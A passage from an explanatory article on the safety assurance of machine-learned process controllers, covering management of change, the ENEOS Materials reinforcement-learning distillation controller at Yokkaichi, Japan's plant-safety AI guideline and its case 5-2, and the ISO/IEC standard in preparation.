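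Demands on the protection system are worth counting because they occur far more often than accidents. A few months of records can therefore show whether a retrained network causes more demands than the old one did.

### Management of change

Management of change is the procedure that stops plant operators from relying on old evidence after the conditions it was gathered under have changed. Before anyone alters a plant, someone must describe the change and assess its effect on safety, and an authorised person must approve it. Staff then update the plant's documents and training. The US process safety rule exempts only a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification.

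That exemption suits a valve, whose specification can state its size, material and closing speed. But a retrained network can meet the same specification as the old one and still behave differently in untested states, so new weights should always count as a change.

For the tank, a change-control form could state in advance what each change invalidates:

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that remains |
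|---|---|---|
| New weights | Operating hours, simulated runs, proofs about the network | Plant model, tests of the trip |
| Larger pump, with the feed limiter removed | Containment, timing of the trip | Verified runs at feed rates up to 1 |
| Syrup instead of water | Operating hours, plant model, every simulated run | Lipschitz constant of the network |
| Trip sensor of the same make as the controller's | Independence of control and protection | Plant model, verified runs |

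In a chemical plant, changes near a unit can also affect its model. *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, gives the example of removing a neighbouring piece of equipment. This can expose the unit to different sun and wind, and so affect a model that is itself unchanged. An ordinary change form for the unit would not include the removal.

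Slow changes, such as scale building up in the tank's outlet, are harder to control because no one decides to make them, so no one fills in a form to report them. The safety case should therefore state a measurable condition under which its evidence expires. For example, the fully open outlet drains at a rate of 1.2 when clean and must drain at a rate of at least 1 to handle the highest permitted feed rate. The engineers could test the outlet every month and withdraw the evidence if the rate falls below 1.1.

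### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used a learned controller on a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant since 2022. The facts come from the company and the controller's supplier, Yokogawa. The fullest account is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report on a talk that Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials gave at a Yokogawa conference in 2026. Yokogawa also sponsored the report.

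The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Conventional automatic control had not managed this, partly because the weather disturbs the process. The companies introduced the learned controller in four stages:

1. They built a dynamic simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it by reinforcement learning.
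2. Engineers reviewed its actions, their safety and the likely energy savings. If they could not explain its behaviour or the savings were unclear, it went back to training.
3. For six months, operators looked at each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system.
4. The controller then set the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off and return to conventional control.

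In its first long test, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

Over the following year, the controller handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and daily changes in the feedstock. It used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. By the time of Sakura's talk, it had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and ENEOS Materials had traced no problems to the model.

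This is good evidence that a controller trained in a simulator can work on a real plant through ordinary variation. The simulator was accurate enough for the purpose, a part of the transfer argument that simulation alone cannot establish. The hand-entry stage went further than shadow operation because the plant responded to the controller's recommendations when operators accepted them. The effects of rejected recommendations stayed unknown until the controller took over, and after that its rule-based limits prevented the most extreme actions.

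The case is weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions. The 40°C swing is the normal difference between winter and summer at the site, and feedstock changes every day, so the plant had operated under these conditions many times and its data could include them. The learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, also differs from a typical neural network. Kernel methods estimate what to do in a new state from its similarity to states in the training data, so the column's record is little evidence of how a deep network would behave in a new state.

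The operating record is too short to cover rare faults. The 840 clean hours are compatible with an average of one failure every 280 hours. Four years of uninterrupted operation would be about 35,000 hours, which is compatible with one failure every 16 months. That is still well short of the 300,000 hours needed for SIL 1. If a fault such as a particular sensor sticking occurs on average once in 20 years, there is an 82 per cent chance that it did not occur in those four years. The companies have not published counts of alarms, trips or takeovers for the whole period, which would be more informative than the absence of accidents.

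The operating hours also come from more than one version of the controller. According to Yokogawa, a new model with higher stability began operating in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, so the 840 hours came from its predecessor. But a joint statement with ENEOS Materials (Yokogawa, 2023) lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a routine shutdown. Both accounts can be true if the old model still worked and the company chose to improve it anyway. Someone building a prior-use argument would need the version history, because the benefit is evidence of robustness only if the same weights ran before and after the modifications.

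None of this makes the installation unsafe, because the plant's protection does not depend on the controller's ability to generalise. Sakura's key principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". ENEOS Materials can also return to its current model if a new one performs poorly, so the hours already collected keep their value.

### The Japanese guideline and case 5-2

The ministries' guideline gives Yokogawa's butadiene project as its example of AI for the "optimization of operation". The companion *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes the assessment as case 5-2, by Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR. The case concerns a distillation column and a controller trained by reinforcement learning. *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook from Japan's industry ministry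 (METI), lists the two companies' project as an AI control system for a butadiene plant. JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022, so case 5-2 concerns the Yokkaichi project.

It does not, however, assess the system that runs the column today. The record dates from March 2021, ten months before the 840-hour run, and describes a system that advised an operator, who decided whether to follow the advice. The level of safety the guideline requires of the AI depends partly on that human check. In the guideline's example, the operator, an external check on the AI's output and an independent shutdown system together justify "no SIL" for the learned component, though the guideline stresses that each application needs its own judgement. The companies removed the operator's check, one of the premises of that justification, when they closed the loop.

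Under the guideline, developers should ensure coverage by identifying the factors that matter, such as raw materials and operating procedures, and preparing cases that combine them with serious risks. Test data should represent the seasons and times of day in which the system will work and include disturbances such as weather. Developers need a simulator because a real plant cannot safely supply enough data near the limits of its equipment, and they must verify the simulator thoroughly. Even a controller that could keep learning in service must pass tests before start-up.

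Case 5-2 broadly follows this pattern. The training data came from the simulator and the test data from the real plant over the previous year. A year of data includes every season, which suggests that the later temperature swings were familiar conditions. But recorded data, like shadow operation, cannot show what the plant would have done under the controller's own settings.

For untested conditions, the guideline relies mainly on limits. It advises restricting the AI's output, because pushing a process to its limit for efficiency can make it unstable. It also advises operators to confirm that raw materials stay within the expected "interpolation range", and developers to update the model when equipment or procedures change. Case 5-2 accordingly limits the recommendations to the range that is safe for the equipment and asks for a minimum accuracy under various conditions.

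In case 5-1, by the oil company ENEOS Corporation and the AI firm Preferred Networks, the system's output acts directly on the plant, and the system must report when it is outside its trained range, with the message "this is an unknown field". The developers must also limit how often it mistakes an untrained region for a trained one. The summary of case 5-2 includes no such requirement. That was defensible while an operator approved every setting, but the requirement matters more for the closed-loop controller at Yokkaichi. A range limit on the valves cannot replace it, because a setting can be within the permitted range and still be wrong for the plant's current state.

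The assessment also lacks independence. According to Yokogawa's account, Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the project, and Masataka Masutani, the JSR manager who took it up, had served together on the committee that wrote the guideline. Their experience probably made the guideline more practical, but a safety case would need a reviewer from outside both companies.

### The international standard in preparation

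TR 5469 describes methods and risks without setting requirements. According to the report, mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. ISO and IEC are now preparing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1, which they registered as a project in May 2024, will contain the requirements. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 will give examples. Voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. The text can still change considerably in response to comments from national standards bodies.

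According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, the scope of Part 1 includes both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Yokkaichi uses the second arrangement, which engineers can already build under IEC 61511. There are still no agreed international requirements for a trained network inside the safety function itself.
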